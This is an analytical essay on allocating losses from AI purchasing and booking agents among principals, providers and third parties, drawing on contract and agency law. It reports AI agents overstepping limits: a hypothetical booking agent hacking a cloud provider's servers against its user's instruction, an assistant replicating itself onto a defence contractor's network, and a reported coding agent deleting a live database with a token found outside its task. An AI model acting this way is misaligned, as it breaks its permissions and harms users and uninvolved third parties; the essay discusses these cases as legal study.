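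Memory of the documents probably doesn't explain the results for the recent contracts. Two of the models had finished training before companies filed 112 of the 119, and they did just as well on those. But the errors were concentrated in the less standard terms. The models were right about 98% of promissory notes, which follow familiar templates, but only 61% of indemnification provisions, in which one side agrees to cover certain losses of the other. All six got the same five contracts wrong, and each of those had a term that reversed a usual default. One let a company pass on its licence to anybody without asking the owner. (Arbel and Hoffman used a model to judge which terms were unusual, and they treat that classification as only suggestive.)

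They point out that 60% on unusual terms still beats every group of people they tested. But no people read the redrafted contracts or the 119 recent ones, so this compares models on hard terms with people on a more ordinary mix of terms. In another test, on 145 agreements, the models had to say which side should win. On the disputes the models found hardest, reading the contract raised their accuracy from 26% to 49%, which is a large improvement but no better than chance.

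These results are more encouraging for a general default rule than for a judge who wants to know what two particular companies would have agreed. A default needs to suit most parties, and the models were very good at predicting ordinary terms, but they were much less reliable when a company had wanted something different.

### Events that nobody wrote about

Sykes and other critics argue that judges lack the information to compare two parties' costs. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that if a model can predict the missing term, a judge doesn't need to compare those costs or estimate how risk-averse anyone is. They would let each side submit a model's prediction as evidence if it disclosed the model, the prompt and the settings. The other side could run its own test, and the judge would still decide the case and give reasons.

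They also propose that companies name a model in the contract and run it before signing to see how it would fill each gap. A grower who disliked the prediction about crop failure could then ask for a clause to cover it. Naming several models would protect the companies less than they might hope, because models tend to make the same mistakes. On two of the five contracts that all six models got wrong, they all chose the same wrong answer.

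This approach makes the cost comparison unnecessary in some cases but doesn't make it easier. It also depends on hidden terms resembling missing ones. The parties had thought of every term that Arbel and Hoffman hid and had agreed on its wording, but they did neither for an unforeseen event. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that their test most closely matches cases where the parties agreed on a term but failed to write it down. They think it also comes close to cases where the parties would predictably have agreed if they had considered the point, and they guess that these two kinds of case make up most live contract disputes. The test is little help when the parties disagreed or didn't want a court to fill the gap.

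Unwritten terms might be easier to predict in some respects, since people tend to leave out what seems obvious. But parties usually settle when the answer is obvious, so the gaps that reach a judge are likely to be harder to fill than average.

When the parties simply overlooked an event, a model's ability to predict what they would have agreed depends largely on whether other people have thought of that event. Many contracts mention storms, so a model has plenty of evidence about what two companies that forgot to mention them would have agreed. It would have found few clauses about a ship stuck across the Suez Canal, which matters because the models got most of their accuracy from general expectations. A model could treat the blockage as an ordinary transport delay, as Triantis's argument about broad categories would suggest, but the result would then depend on choosing the right category.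 An AI agent would have the same difficulty guessing its principal's wishes after a strange event.

### Whether the terms follow cost

Arbel and Hoffman did not test whether the terms put risks on the party who could bear them at lower cost, and they collected no information about what either side could have spent on precautions or insurance. Their three main contracts would also be a poor sample for such a test, because only the artist's fall resembles the outside events that arise in excuse cases. The worker chose to settle, and the tea company misjudged how many bottles it would need. In both disputes, the hidden term put the loss on the party who could most easily have avoided it, as the superior risk bearer theory would predict.

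The concert case is less clear. The artist was better able to avoid a fall, but an agency with many performers could probably absorb a lost commission more easily than an injured performer could pay one. The hidden term protected the agency, which fits the theory only if the artist's ability to avoid a fall matters more than the agency's ability to spread the risk. Nobody could tell from the contract whether it does.

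Bargaining power may also influence the terms. When Arbel and Hoffman redrafted the rest of a contract to favour the other side, the models' predictions about the hidden term shifted towards that side too, as if a company that had won the other terms would also win this one. Posner and Rosenfield would instead expect a company with a strong bargaining position to use it to get a better price, leaving each risk with the party who could bear it more cheaply.

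That is only indirect evidence about real companies, since a model helped write the redrafted versions. But if real contracts follow the same pattern, even a perfect prediction of the hypothetical bargain would sometimes put the loss on the worse risk bearer. A direct test would need contracts whose clauses about floods, strikes and shortages had been hidden, and an estimate of what it would have cost each company to prevent or insure against those events.

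## The case that the principal should bear the loss

The firm that wanted 500 machine parts and the provider of its AI purchasing agent probably have no clause about floods, and judges have few similar contracts from which to predict what the two would have agreed to. So a judge would have to compare the parties directly. On most of the points that mattered to Posner and Rosenfield, the firm seems better able to bear the extra $30,000.

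### What the firm knows

When a firm buys parts through an agent, only the firm knows what the parts are for. Rasmusen's *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (2004) starts from a case in which a buyer's agent orders exactly the right goods and the buyer then finds he can't use them. Although the seller could conceivably have asked whether the buyer needed them, Rasmusen puts the loss on the buyer, who should know better than anyone what he wants and how much he is willing to pay. He calls the buyer the least-cost avoider, the party who can most easily avoid the harm. This is the prevention half of the superior risk bearer theory.

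Rasmusen compared a buyer with a seller, but a provider usually knows no more than a seller does about why the firm wants the parts. The instruction contains a quantity, a date and a spending limit. It doesn't mention the spare parts in the firm's storeroom or the customer who would accept a late delivery. An agent with access to the firm's stock records and email might learn about both, but the firm decides what access to give it.

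This knowledge matters most after the flood. Suppose the firm could wait three weeks for the factory to reopen and then buy at the old price, and the delay would cost it $12,000. A firm that bears its own losses will wait, because buying now costs $30,000 extra. If the provider had to cover overspending but not the cost of a delay, the firm would buy the parts now for $80,000 and bill the provider for the extra $30,000, which is $18,000 more than waiting would have cost. A court could refuse to compensate the firm for a loss it could have avoided, but the provider would first have to prove that waiting was possible, using evidence that only the firm has.

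The firm alone also chose the numbers in the instruction. If the provider had to pay whatever the parts cost above the price limit, the firm could get more protection just by setting a lower limit. With a limit of $40,000, the same flood would cost the provider $40,000. An unrealistically early deadline would have a similar effect.

Most of the useful precautions before a flood belong to the firm too. It can order earlier, keep more stock or approve a second supplier. It may already have insurance against interrupted supply, and if it places hundreds of orders a year, an occasional bad one is a normal business expense. (A small workshop that places three orders a year is in a much weaker position.)

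### Taking the gains and the losses

The firm keeps the savings when prices fall. If the agent had found the parts for $35,000, the firm would have spent $15,000 less than it allowed, and the provider would have earned only its usual fee. Suppose that fee is $20 an order and each order carries a 2% chance of a $30,000 loss. The average loss is then $600 an order, so a provider that covered it would have to charge at least $620. The firm would be paying at least 31 times as much, nearly all of it for insurance it might not want.

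*A Theory of Agency Law* (Dalley, 2011) explains almost all of agency law by matching costs with benefits. A principal who chooses to do business through an agent must bear the foreseeable costs of that choice and in return is entitled to the benefits. The law treats what the agent does as if the principal had done it herself.

That last idea gives the firm's provider a good defence. If one of the firm's employees had telephoned the sellers instead, the flood would have raised the price by just as much. Using an AI agent didn't cause the loss, so it is hard to see why the provider should compensate the firm. The defence is weaker if the employee would have ordered a week earlier or known of another supplier, because using the agent would then have contributed to the loss.

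The argument from benefits is less decisive than it looks. Rasmusen points out that an agent who makes trading cheaper helps everyone involved, including the seller, who can get a higher price. He therefore thinks benefit is a poor test of whose agent someone is, and would ask who controls the agent. Control of an AI agent is divided, since the firm writes the instruction and the provider determines how the system responds.

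Dalley also limits the principal's responsibility to consequences that a reasonable person could foresee. She counts the normal operation of the natural world among these, so an ordinary flood would qualify even if nobody at the firm had thought of one. For a truly bizarre event, her principle gives no reason to charge either the firm or the provider. Someone still has to bear the loss, and the firm seems a sensible choice because it would have borne the loss without an agent.

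Even on this account, the provider should bear the loss from some outside changes. Dalley distinguishes the expenses of a principal's business from the costs of being an agent, such as work clothes, commuting and general education, which agents pay for themselves. A flood that closes the parts factory raises the firm's purchasing costs, which are expenses of its business. If a flood closes the provider's data centre and the provider has to rent computers elsewhere, the extra expense is a cost of being an AI agent provider. A provider that has agreed to a fixed fee should normally absorb it.

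### Reimbursing a human agent

Human agency law puts many losses on the principal through a duty to indemnify, which means to reimburse someone for an expense or loss. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of the American rules. Its section 8.14, which the Supreme Court of Mississippi's *General American Life Insurance Company v. Stephen McCraw* (2007) quotes in full and adopts, requires a principal to indemnify an agent when:

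- a contract between them requires it;
- the agent makes a payment within the scope of its actual authority;
- the agent makes a payment that benefits the principal, unless the agent was meddling by making it; or
- the agent suffers a loss that, given how the two are related, it is fair for the principal to bear.

Everything after the first item is a default rule.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an employer who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and says nothing about cost. The assistant chooses a $150 courier, although others would have charged $100 or $75. Because the document was urgent and the employer gave no direction on cost, the assistant could reasonably believe that the employer would approve. If the assistant paid personally, the employer has to repay the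 $150.

The Mississippi case involved a less predictable expense. McCraw had sold a life insurance policy for General American, and the customer sued both, alleging fraud among other things. The company refused to pay for his defence. A jury awarded McCraw $150,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages against the company, but the trial judge struck out the punitive damages. The state's Supreme Court agreed with the judge and also ruled out any payment for emotional distress, because indemnity is only reimbursement. That left McCraw's legal expenses, which he put at $44,156.95, and a new jury had to decide whether the company should in fairness bear them.

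The court noted limits to this duty. A principal need not cover losses from unauthorised action that didn't benefit the principal, losses caused solely by the agent's own wrongful acts, or unreasonable amounts. Dalley describes an exception in the earlier Restatement for agents who were at fault, which would include careless ones. When an agent's wrongdoing injures someone else, the agent may have to indemnify the principal instead. Under NMOneSource's *Vicarious liability; indemnity between tortfeasors*, a New Mexico jury instruction, a blameless principal is entitled to this indemnity. These exceptions mostly concern errors and misconduct, so they don't change the basic rule that the principal bears losses from bad luck.

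A change in circumstances can also end an agent's authority. According to the American Law Institute's summary, this happens when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. If a human buyer knows that the firm has just lost its only customer for the finished machines, he can't order the parts anyway and then demand repayment on the grounds that he followed his instructions.

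Suppose a human buyer had paid for the 500 parts with his own money after the flood. If his instructions allowed him to pay the going price, the firm would owe him the full $80,000. If they limited him to $50,000, he would have exceeded his authority, unless he had some special power to act in an emergency. To recover his money, he would then probably have to argue that the purchase benefited the firm. That argument would be strong if the firm stood to lose $100,000 without the parts, but weak if it could have waited at a cost of $12,000.

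An AI agent spends the firm's money, so there is nobody to reimburse. Desai and Riedl also argue that software isn't legally an agent, because it can't consent to the relationship. They expect the provider's terms of service to govern instead. Section 8.14 therefore supports the case only by analogy. It shows that when people delegate work, the law normally treats unavoidable expenses as part of the principal's business.

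Rasmusen assumes that an agent usually can't absorb the principal's losses, because the agent is too poor or too hard to sue. That describes an AI agent well, but the analogy is weaker for a large provider, which may have more money than the firm.

### The contract with the seller

If the AI agent accepts the seller's price of $80,000, the seller needs to know who owes the money. This is a question of attribution, or linking an action to a person. The main international text on this is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024 for countries to enact into national law.

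Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Without one, it attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists facts that can help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, controlled its settings or benefited from the action. The user doesn't need to have known about the particular action, and an unexpected outcome doesn't by itself prevent attribution. The guide describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own.

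Other law already supports this position. According to Trellis, an Ohio statute allows electronic agents to form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. Desai and Riedl discuss the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, and the tribunal rejected the argument. That case involved an error by the chatbot, whereas the seller of the machine parts is relying on an order that may contain no mistake.

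Countries that adopt the Model Law can also choose to include article 8, on unexpected actions. It stops the other party from relying on a system's action if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Suppose the firm has ordered 500 parts from the same seller every spring and its agent orders 50,000. The seller should probably realise that something has gone wrong, so article 8 may protect the firm. It would help the firm much less after the flood, because the order looks normal if $80,000 is the going price and the seller doesn't know about the spending limit.

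In article 8, "unexpected" describes what the system did. A purchase the system makes because of a flood can be unsurprising even if nobody expected the flood. The guide leaves unexpected events to existing law, including the rules on excuse, so article 8 doesn't give the firm a new way out of a bad bargain.

Rasmusen discusses a case that combined an accident with a broken spending limit. In 1863 a cotton buyer's agent agreed to pay 40 cents a pound for 144 bales. His principal had told him to pay 30 cents on average and not to take ownership until the cotton reached Memphis. Fire destroyed 90 of the bales before they could be loaded onto a boat. In *Butler v. Maples* (1869), the US Supreme Court made the principal pay for the burnt cotton, because the seller had no practical way to learn of the private instructions.

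These rules settle whether the contract binds the firm to the seller, but not whether the firm can recover anything from the provider. UNCITRAL's guide starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of its output, but this concerns the user's dealings with the other party to the contract. The guide adds that the Model Law doesn't affect any claim the user may have against the company that supplied the system. If the firm owed the seller $80,000, article 7 would apply in the same way whether the firm was entitled to recover $30,000 from the provider or nothing.

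Rasmusen's reasons for making the principal bear the loss apply only partly when the alternative is to charge the provider. He argues that a principal can choose, instruct and monitor an agent more easily than a seller who may deal with the agent only once. A provider is much better placed to do this than that seller, because it built the system and can test it before anyone uses it. But the firm using the agent knows its own needs better than either the provider or the seller does.

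The firm and the provider can also replace a bad default rule more easily than the firm and the seller can. Rasmusen notes that a principal can't rely on a wayward agent to negotiate a better rule with the seller, since the agent is the source of the problem. The firm and the provider deal with each other without the agent, so they can write their own term about price rises, although many customers will just get the provider's standard terms.

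### Users who can't inspect the model

A principal can choose the deadline and the budget, but usually can't inspect the model or change how it behaves. Raji and Bashir (2026) review legal work on this problem in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*. Among the scholars they cover, Noam Kolt argues that it is hard to determine what an AI agent knows and how much discretion it has, and that the rewards and penalties used with human agents may not work on it. Lior, whom they also cover, would identify the principal by involvement, supervision and direct control, so a developer can be a principal too. She would place the main burden of liability on manufacturers. Both scholars address harm that AI systems cause, not outside changes such as floods.

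Inspecting the model wouldn't have warned the firm about the flood, but the objection matters when the agent adds to the loss. Suppose the remaining seller asked $55,000 on the day after the flood and $80,000 three days later. The agent spent those three days retrying the closed factory's website and didn't alert the firm, which would have approved the extra $5,000. The flood caused $5,000 of the loss, and the agent's delay caused the other $25,000. The case for charging the principal is strong for the $5,000, but it doesn't extend to the $25,000, which came from a defect that only the provider could have found and fixed.

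The argument is harder still to apply to consumers, many of whom already shop with AI. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026) cites a survey in which 46% of EU consumers used AI tools to discover products and 63% to compare offers. Those tools only help people choose, but CERRE describes the next stage as agents that can also act for the shopper. Someone who asks an agent to book a $2,000 family holiday knows why the trip matters and what else would do, just as the firm knows why it needs the parts. But she probably can't estimate the chance that a storm will close the airport, and she has no other trips over which to spread the loss. Her knowledge helps her choose a response to the storm, but it doesn't enable her to insure against it cheaply.

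There is some sign that lawmakers may treat consumers separately. The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer* (2025) announced model rules for consumers who use AI assistants. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a separate working draft for contracts between businesses.

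### Spending limits as a cheap precaution

The reply is that a user can limit what an AI agent may do without understanding how its model works. Desai and Riedl emphasise that software agents act through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program make specified requests of another. An agent can't complete a purchase unless the seller's system accepts it. Desai and Riedl also think engineers can make software report to its user more reliably than the law can make a human agent report to a principal.

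*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that an agent's unpredictability is a foreseeable risk, because published incidents have shown agents exceeding their instructions. It concludes that a responsible company director couldn't approve such an agent without limiting its authority and keeping the power to revoke it. The argument concerns harm from an agent's own conduct, but the same precautions can reduce losses when outside circumstances change.

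In the machine-parts example, the firm could use a payment account that refuses any order above $50,000 and sends an alert. The firm would then make the decision itself, wait for the factory to reopen, and lose $12,000 instead of $30,000. With a 2% chance of a flood, that $18,000 saving is worth $360 per order on average, and setting up the limit should cost much less than that.

A limit that appears only in the instruction may fail, though. The agent may misread it, and the firm may still have to pay a seller who didn't know about it, as the cotton buyer did in *Butler*. A limit can also cost the firm money when nobody is available to answer the alert. If the firm would lose $100,000 without the parts and the last ones sell overnight, refusing to spend the extra $30,000 leaves it $70,000 worse off. But the firm is the party that could have foreseen those stakes and set a higher limit.

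Consumers get less from this precaution. A $2,000 limit prevents an agent from spending $5,000 on replacement flights, but it doesn't recover the cost of a holiday that a storm ruined. Most consumers also depend on the provider or a bank to supply a limit the agent can't exceed. If nobody offers them one, it's unfair to blame them for not using it.

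## The case that the provider or the AI agent should bear the loss

Shoppers rely on the provider for a spending limit because the provider determines how the agent works, including how it responds to unexpected events. When a flood closes the machine-parts factory, whether the agent looks for a second supplier or keeps retrying the first depends mostly on training and software the firm never sees. The provider may therefore be better placed than the firm to reduce the loss from a flood, even though it can't prevent one.

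### One correction for every customer

Suppose the provider's customers place 10,000 orders a year, and each order has a 2% chance of a disruption that costs the customer $30,000. For $200,000, the provider could train the agent to search for other suppliers as soon as a factory closes, which would cut the average loss per disruption to $25,000. A firm that places 100 orders a year would save $10,000 a year, so it would need 20 years to recover the cost if it paid for the training itself. All the customers together would save $1 million a year. In the first year, the training would cost $20 an order and save $100 an order, so the provider can prevent this part of the loss much more cheaply than a single customer can.

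The provider also learns about problems sooner. A firm whose agent spends three days retrying a closed factory's website sees one odd failure and may blame bad luck. The provider might find 40 such failures in its records and fix their cause with one update. It loses this advantage if customers download the model and run it on their own computers, because it may never hear about the failures and can't make anyone install the update.

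A provider might do this work even if it owed customers nothing, since customers should be willing to pay a higher fee for an agent that saves them $100 an order. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, considers this possibility in an economic analysis of tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. People who choose to use an AI agent and bear the resulting losses have good reason to be careful about when they trust it. If they also knew how well each agent performed, they would buy the better ones, and providers wouldn't need the threat of liability to improve their agents. Herbosch doubts that users can know enough, because a provider can't fully describe a system to customers if it can't fully predict what the system will do. The problem gets worse as agents become more complex.

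Herbosch therefore favours strict liability for developers, which means they would pay even if nobody proved they were careless. A user's own carelessness would reduce the claim, and a developer wouldn't pay for harm caused by a user's free and informed choice to rely on the agent. Herbosch would also reduce the developer's share when the public gets much of the benefit, as when self-driving cars make the roads safer for everyone. A large firm that uses an agent after reading that it checks only approved suppliers has probably made an informed choice, but a shopper who just clicks "agree" probably hasn't.

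This argument is about harm that AI agents cause, so it applies to the $25,000 that the firm in the earlier example lost because its agent wasted three days, but not to the loss from the flood itself. Separating the two losses requires evidence about what the agent did and what a better one would have done, and the provider holds most of that evidence. Herbosch discusses a former EU proposal to shift the burden of proof in AI cases, which would at least have given companies a reason to keep thorough records.

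### Small premiums from many customers

A provider can also turn rare, large losses into a regular charge. With 10,000 orders a year, it should expect about 200 disruptions, costing $6 million in total. If the disruptions are unrelated, the standard deviation is about $420,000, or 7% of that total. Charging $700 an order would then cover the losses in nearly every year, although the calculation would not hold if one flood hit many customers at once. The argument is old in product liability. Herbosch cites *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a California case about an exploding bottle, for the view that producers are well placed to distribute the cost of accidents or insure against it.

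Small customers would gain the most if the provider bore the loss. A workshop that places three orders a year has about a 6% chance each year of losing $30,000, which might put it out of business, so it could sensibly pay $700 an order to avoid that risk. A company with hundreds of orders already loses a fairly steady amount, about $600 an order, and would be paying an extra $100 each time for protection it hardly needs. The provider's ability to spread losses therefore supports offering cover more strongly than it supports making every customer pay for it.

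### A booking agent that broke into a server

Most legal discussion of providers' liability concerns a different kind of loss, the harm that an agent does to other people. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, published in May 2026 by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), works through one such case in detail. The paper summarises discussions among more than 20 people from law firms, universities, government and industry, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

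In the imagined case, Alice uses a general-purpose AI agent from a company called Y. She gives it access to a document with her personal and card details, stored with a cloud company called Z, and tells it to ask her before taking any high-impact action. She then asks it to sign her up for a popular class when registration opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document and hacks into Z's servers to get the data. This disrupts Z's business and exposes other people's files, and some of those people lose money to identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it would normally have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might soon have been full.

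The maintenance was an outside change, but from that alone Alice would have lost at most a place in the class. All the losses the group considered came from the agent's response, and they fell on third parties. Z and the people whose files leaked had not chosen Y's agent, and nobody had offered them a lower price for accepting the risk. The firm that needed machine parts, by contrast, chose its provider and could at least have asked for different terms.

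Under the law of negligence, the victims would have to show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused their loss. The group agreed that harm to them was foreseeable but doubted that Y's relationship with them was close enough to create a duty, because Y might then owe one to the whole world. To judge who had been careless, the group looked at what each party controlled:

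- The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and could have disclosed any weaknesses that remained.
- Y could have tested the agent and built in steps for human approval.
- The company that supplied the browser tool had supplied one that worked correctly, though it might have blocked some harmful actions.
- Alice had given a sensible instruction, and constant monitoring would have been a heavy burden for an ordinary user.

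Even if one of them had been careless, the victims would struggle to prove which company's choices led to the hack. The agent's written reasoning suggests that it registered Alice's instruction and disregarded it, so a better prompt probably wouldn't have helped. But such reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect how a model reached a decision. The law also limits damages to foreseeable types of harm, and hacking a server is very different from booking a class. One could reply that financial loss was foreseeable even if the way it happened was not, or that everyone who builds or uses these agents knows they can behave unpredictably.

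Strict liability would spare victims most of these disputes. The group considered letting them claim from any of several companies, or from one company that would pay first and then recover from the others. Some members feared that this would expose companies to unlimited claims. They also objected that a company with good safeguards would be treated the same as one with none. Others replied that both had released a product they knew to be unpredictable. Possible compromises included capping damages and limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or sales to consumers.

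The group left open who should pay when everyone has taken proper precautions and the agent still does something nobody anticipated. It suggested considering what the companies had disclosed, what insurance existed, and whether those who benefit most from the agent also carry the risk. Comparing the parties' costs gives a fairly clear answer for the people whose files leaked. They could do almost nothing to prevent the hack, while the developer and Y could test the agent, improve it and include the cost of accidents in their prices. The answer is less clear for a customer who chose the agent and knows what the task is worth.

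### Control without insurance

Zhang and Xu (2026) also assign responsibility according to control. Their paper, *Delegation Rights*, is mainly about whether a website may block an AI agent that a customer has authorised to use her account. They propose that agents meeting a certified safety standard should get access and that, if something goes wrong, responsibility should fall on the party "best positioned to prevent, monitor, or control the ...". The provider would answer for an agent that exceeded its authority or ignored a cancelled permission, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding a required warning. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model doesn't imply a unique liability rule, so this allocation is a suggestion and not one of their results.

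The principle resembles the superior risk bearer theory but leaves out the ability to insure, which matters most when nobody has done anything wrong. If the purchasing agent ignores its $50,000 limit and pays $80,000, Zhang and Xu would hold the provider responsible because the agent exceeded its authority. If the agent stays within the limit but the parts never arrive, nothing on their list applies. The loss then stays with the firm, even if the provider could have insured against it more cheaply.

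### Overpaying is not a safety defect

Europe's new rules on defective products would not help the firm either. The revised Product Liability Directive, which EU member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, imposes strict liability for defective products, including software. IMDA contrasts it with Singapore's much narrower rules. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for professional purposes, and to data used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a company that has overpaid for machine parts can't.

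A consumer whose agent makes a bad purchase has no claim under the directive either. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and an agent that pays $3,000 for a $2,000 holiday performs badly but is not unsafe. Lawyers call the buyer's loss a pure economic loss because it involves no injury or damage to property. The law usually leaves such losses to contracts, in which buyers and sellers can agree on a price and on who bears which risks. Herbosch notes that American product liability has the same limit, and considers it a shortcoming.

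The limit would affect even the victims in the Singapore case. Z is a company. The agent exposed the other people's files but didn't destroy or corrupt them, and those people's losses from identity theft are financial, so the directive would probably give them nothing.

### What the provider doesn't know

A provider that had to pay for every outside change would be insuring purchases it knows little about. IMDA's group pointed out that model developers have the most influence over an agent's basic behaviour but only a limited view of how people will use it. Companies closer to the customer know somewhat more. Y knew it was selling an assistant for everyday errands, but not that Alice would want a class at midnight.

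This makes cover hard to price. Suppose half of the provider's 10,000 orders carry an average loss of $200 and the other half $1,000. The average is $600, so the provider charges everyone $700. Customers with the safer orders decline the cover, the average loss among the remaining orders rises to $1,000, and the price has to rise with it. If the law made the cover compulsory, customers with the safer orders might stop using the agent. The provider could ask about each purchase and charge according to risk, but it would then be running an insurance business as well as a software company.

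Full cover would also create moral hazard. The firm would have less reason to keep spare parts or approve a second supplier, and it might let the agent make riskier purchases than it would let an employee make. IMDA's group similarly worried that strict liability would give users less reason to use agents responsibly.

Partial cover reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the earlier example, waiting for the factory to reopen would cost the firm $12,000 and buying immediately would cost an extra $30,000. If the provider pays half of the extra price, buying costs the firm $15,000, so it waits. But if waiting would cost $20,000, the firm buys, even though waiting would save the firm and the provider a combined $10,000.

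In practice, the provider's terms will often decide who bears the loss. Y's terms made Alice responsible for everything the agent did and warned that it might act unexpectedly. The group feared that every company in the chain would use similar disclaimers until the end user carried most of the risk. Singapore, like some other countries, restricts certain disclaimers by statute, but the group wanted further study of how far providers should be able to disclaim responsibility.

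These standard terms limit what the superior risk bearer theory can do for consumers, because the theory only supplies default rules. A provider could override a default that favours consumers by adding one sentence to its terms. Protecting them would require a mandatory rule, and the case for one depends on consumers' weak bargaining position and lack of information as well as on who can bear the loss more cheaply. A large firm that can negotiate its own terms needs such a rule much less.

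### An agent with money of its own

AI agents lack legal personality, so making one pay would require a change in the law. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a state could almost certainly grant AI systems some form of legal personality. Scholars and law reform bodies have suggested doing so for driverless cars, to help settle who is liable for accidents.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that people would own and AI agents would run. An A-corp could hold money, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The proposal responds to the difficulty of telling AI agents apart. In the paper's example, someone lets an assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the new setup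 has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one was responsible or even how many there were. Penalising the wrong agent would not deter the one that caused the harm.

With A-corps, a court could trace an action to human owners without counting the agents, because each action would require a digital certificate identifying the A-corp, and a public registry would link the A-corp to its owners. The AI agent in charge could give other agents narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. All the agents would depend on the same pool of money, partly to pay for their computing, so a costly mistake by one would leave less for the rest. Arbel and colleagues expect this to make the agents in charge careful about which others they trust, and expect badly run A-corps to go out of business.

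They are mainly concerned with wrongdoing and broken contracts, but an A-corp would also matter after a flood. Suppose the provider sets up an A-corp with $100,000, and the A-corp promises the firm 500 parts for $50,000. The flood then raises the cost of supplying them to $80,000. The A-corp is in the same position as the human trader in the original example. The firm can sue it, a court has to decide whether the flood excuses it from performing, and the A-corp could have set its price to cover such risks.

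If the court enforces the promise, the provider bears the $30,000 loss, because its investment in the A-corp falls in value by that amount. If the A-corp had only $10,000, the firm would bear the other $20,000. Arbel and colleagues would normally give the owners limited liability, so they could lose only what they had invested. Courts could make exceptions, for example where the owners had given the A-corp too little money for its business. Customers might also refuse to make important deals with an A-corp that couldn't cover the damages.

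*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* draws on maritime law, which allows a claimant to sue a ship when its owner is hard to reach. If nobody pays the claim, a court can have the ship sold. The paper suggests that courts could similarly seize an AI agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software. The funds would be useful to a claimant, but the software might not be, since unlike a ship, it has little resale value if anyone can download a copy.

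The same paper describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. This is the closest case to an agent bearing a loss by itself, because no living owner becomes poorer when the agent pays. Even then, its customers or victims would bear any loss its account couldn't cover.

### Bonds and shared funds

A bond can secure payment without creating a new legal person. The provider sets money aside, and the customer can claim it after a specified event, even if the provider is insolvent or hard to sue. Zhang and Xu suggest that providers of high-risk agents might have to post a bond or hold insurance before certification.

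If 10,000 orders were open at once, a separate $30,000 bond for each would tie up $300 million. A shared fund of about $7 million would nearly always be enough, again assuming that the disruptions were unrelated. The fund's rules would have to define which events it covered. A fund that paid only when an agent disobeyed its instructions would not compensate a firm whose supplier had flooded.

Providers that paid into the fund would probably recover at least part of the cost through higher prices. Herbosch suggests mandatory insurance or government subsidies where an AI system's benefits reach well beyond its users. Such wide benefits could justify using public money for accidents involving self-driving cars, but it is hard to see why taxpayers should cover one firm's loss on machine parts.

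### Whether the agent minds the risk

An AI agent with no money can't insure anyone, even if its indifference to risk might make it look like an ideal insurer. It could be indifferent to a $30,000 loss simply because the firm would pay for it.

Arbel and colleagues argue that capable AI agents pursue goals and will change their behaviour when a penalty makes those goals harder to reach. An A-corp that would have to shut down if it ran out of money might therefore refuse a contract that was profitable on average but carried a small chance of ruin. A human trader who did the same would seem risk-averse, and customers could treat the A-corp that way when negotiating a price. Arbel and colleagues make no claim about what AI agents feel, and a court could decide who owes the $30,000 without knowing whether the agent experiences risk.

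## Who can prevent or insure the losses of AI delegation

Both cases depend on claims about cost, some of which can be checked against events in late 2025 and 2026. Two incidents are publicly documented in enough detail to compare what each party could have done, and insurers began to decide which losses from AI agents they would cover.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details, and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, according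 to PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

To delete anything at Railway, the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails.

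Railway then recovered the data from separate disaster backups. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive and Crane were in touch. The lasting loss was therefore a weekend of disruption, much of which fell on rental companies that had not chosen to use the agent.

At least three companies could have prevented or reduced the loss. PocketOS, the principal, could have kept a recent copy of its database with another company, probably for a modest monthly fee. It could also have used a weaker token, although PocketOS and Railway disagree about how easy that was. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. A Railway engineer, Abdelwahab, replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, some tied to a single project, but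 accepted that Railway's process didn't make it obvious which one to pick. Someone who knows that a narrower token is needed can create one in minutes.

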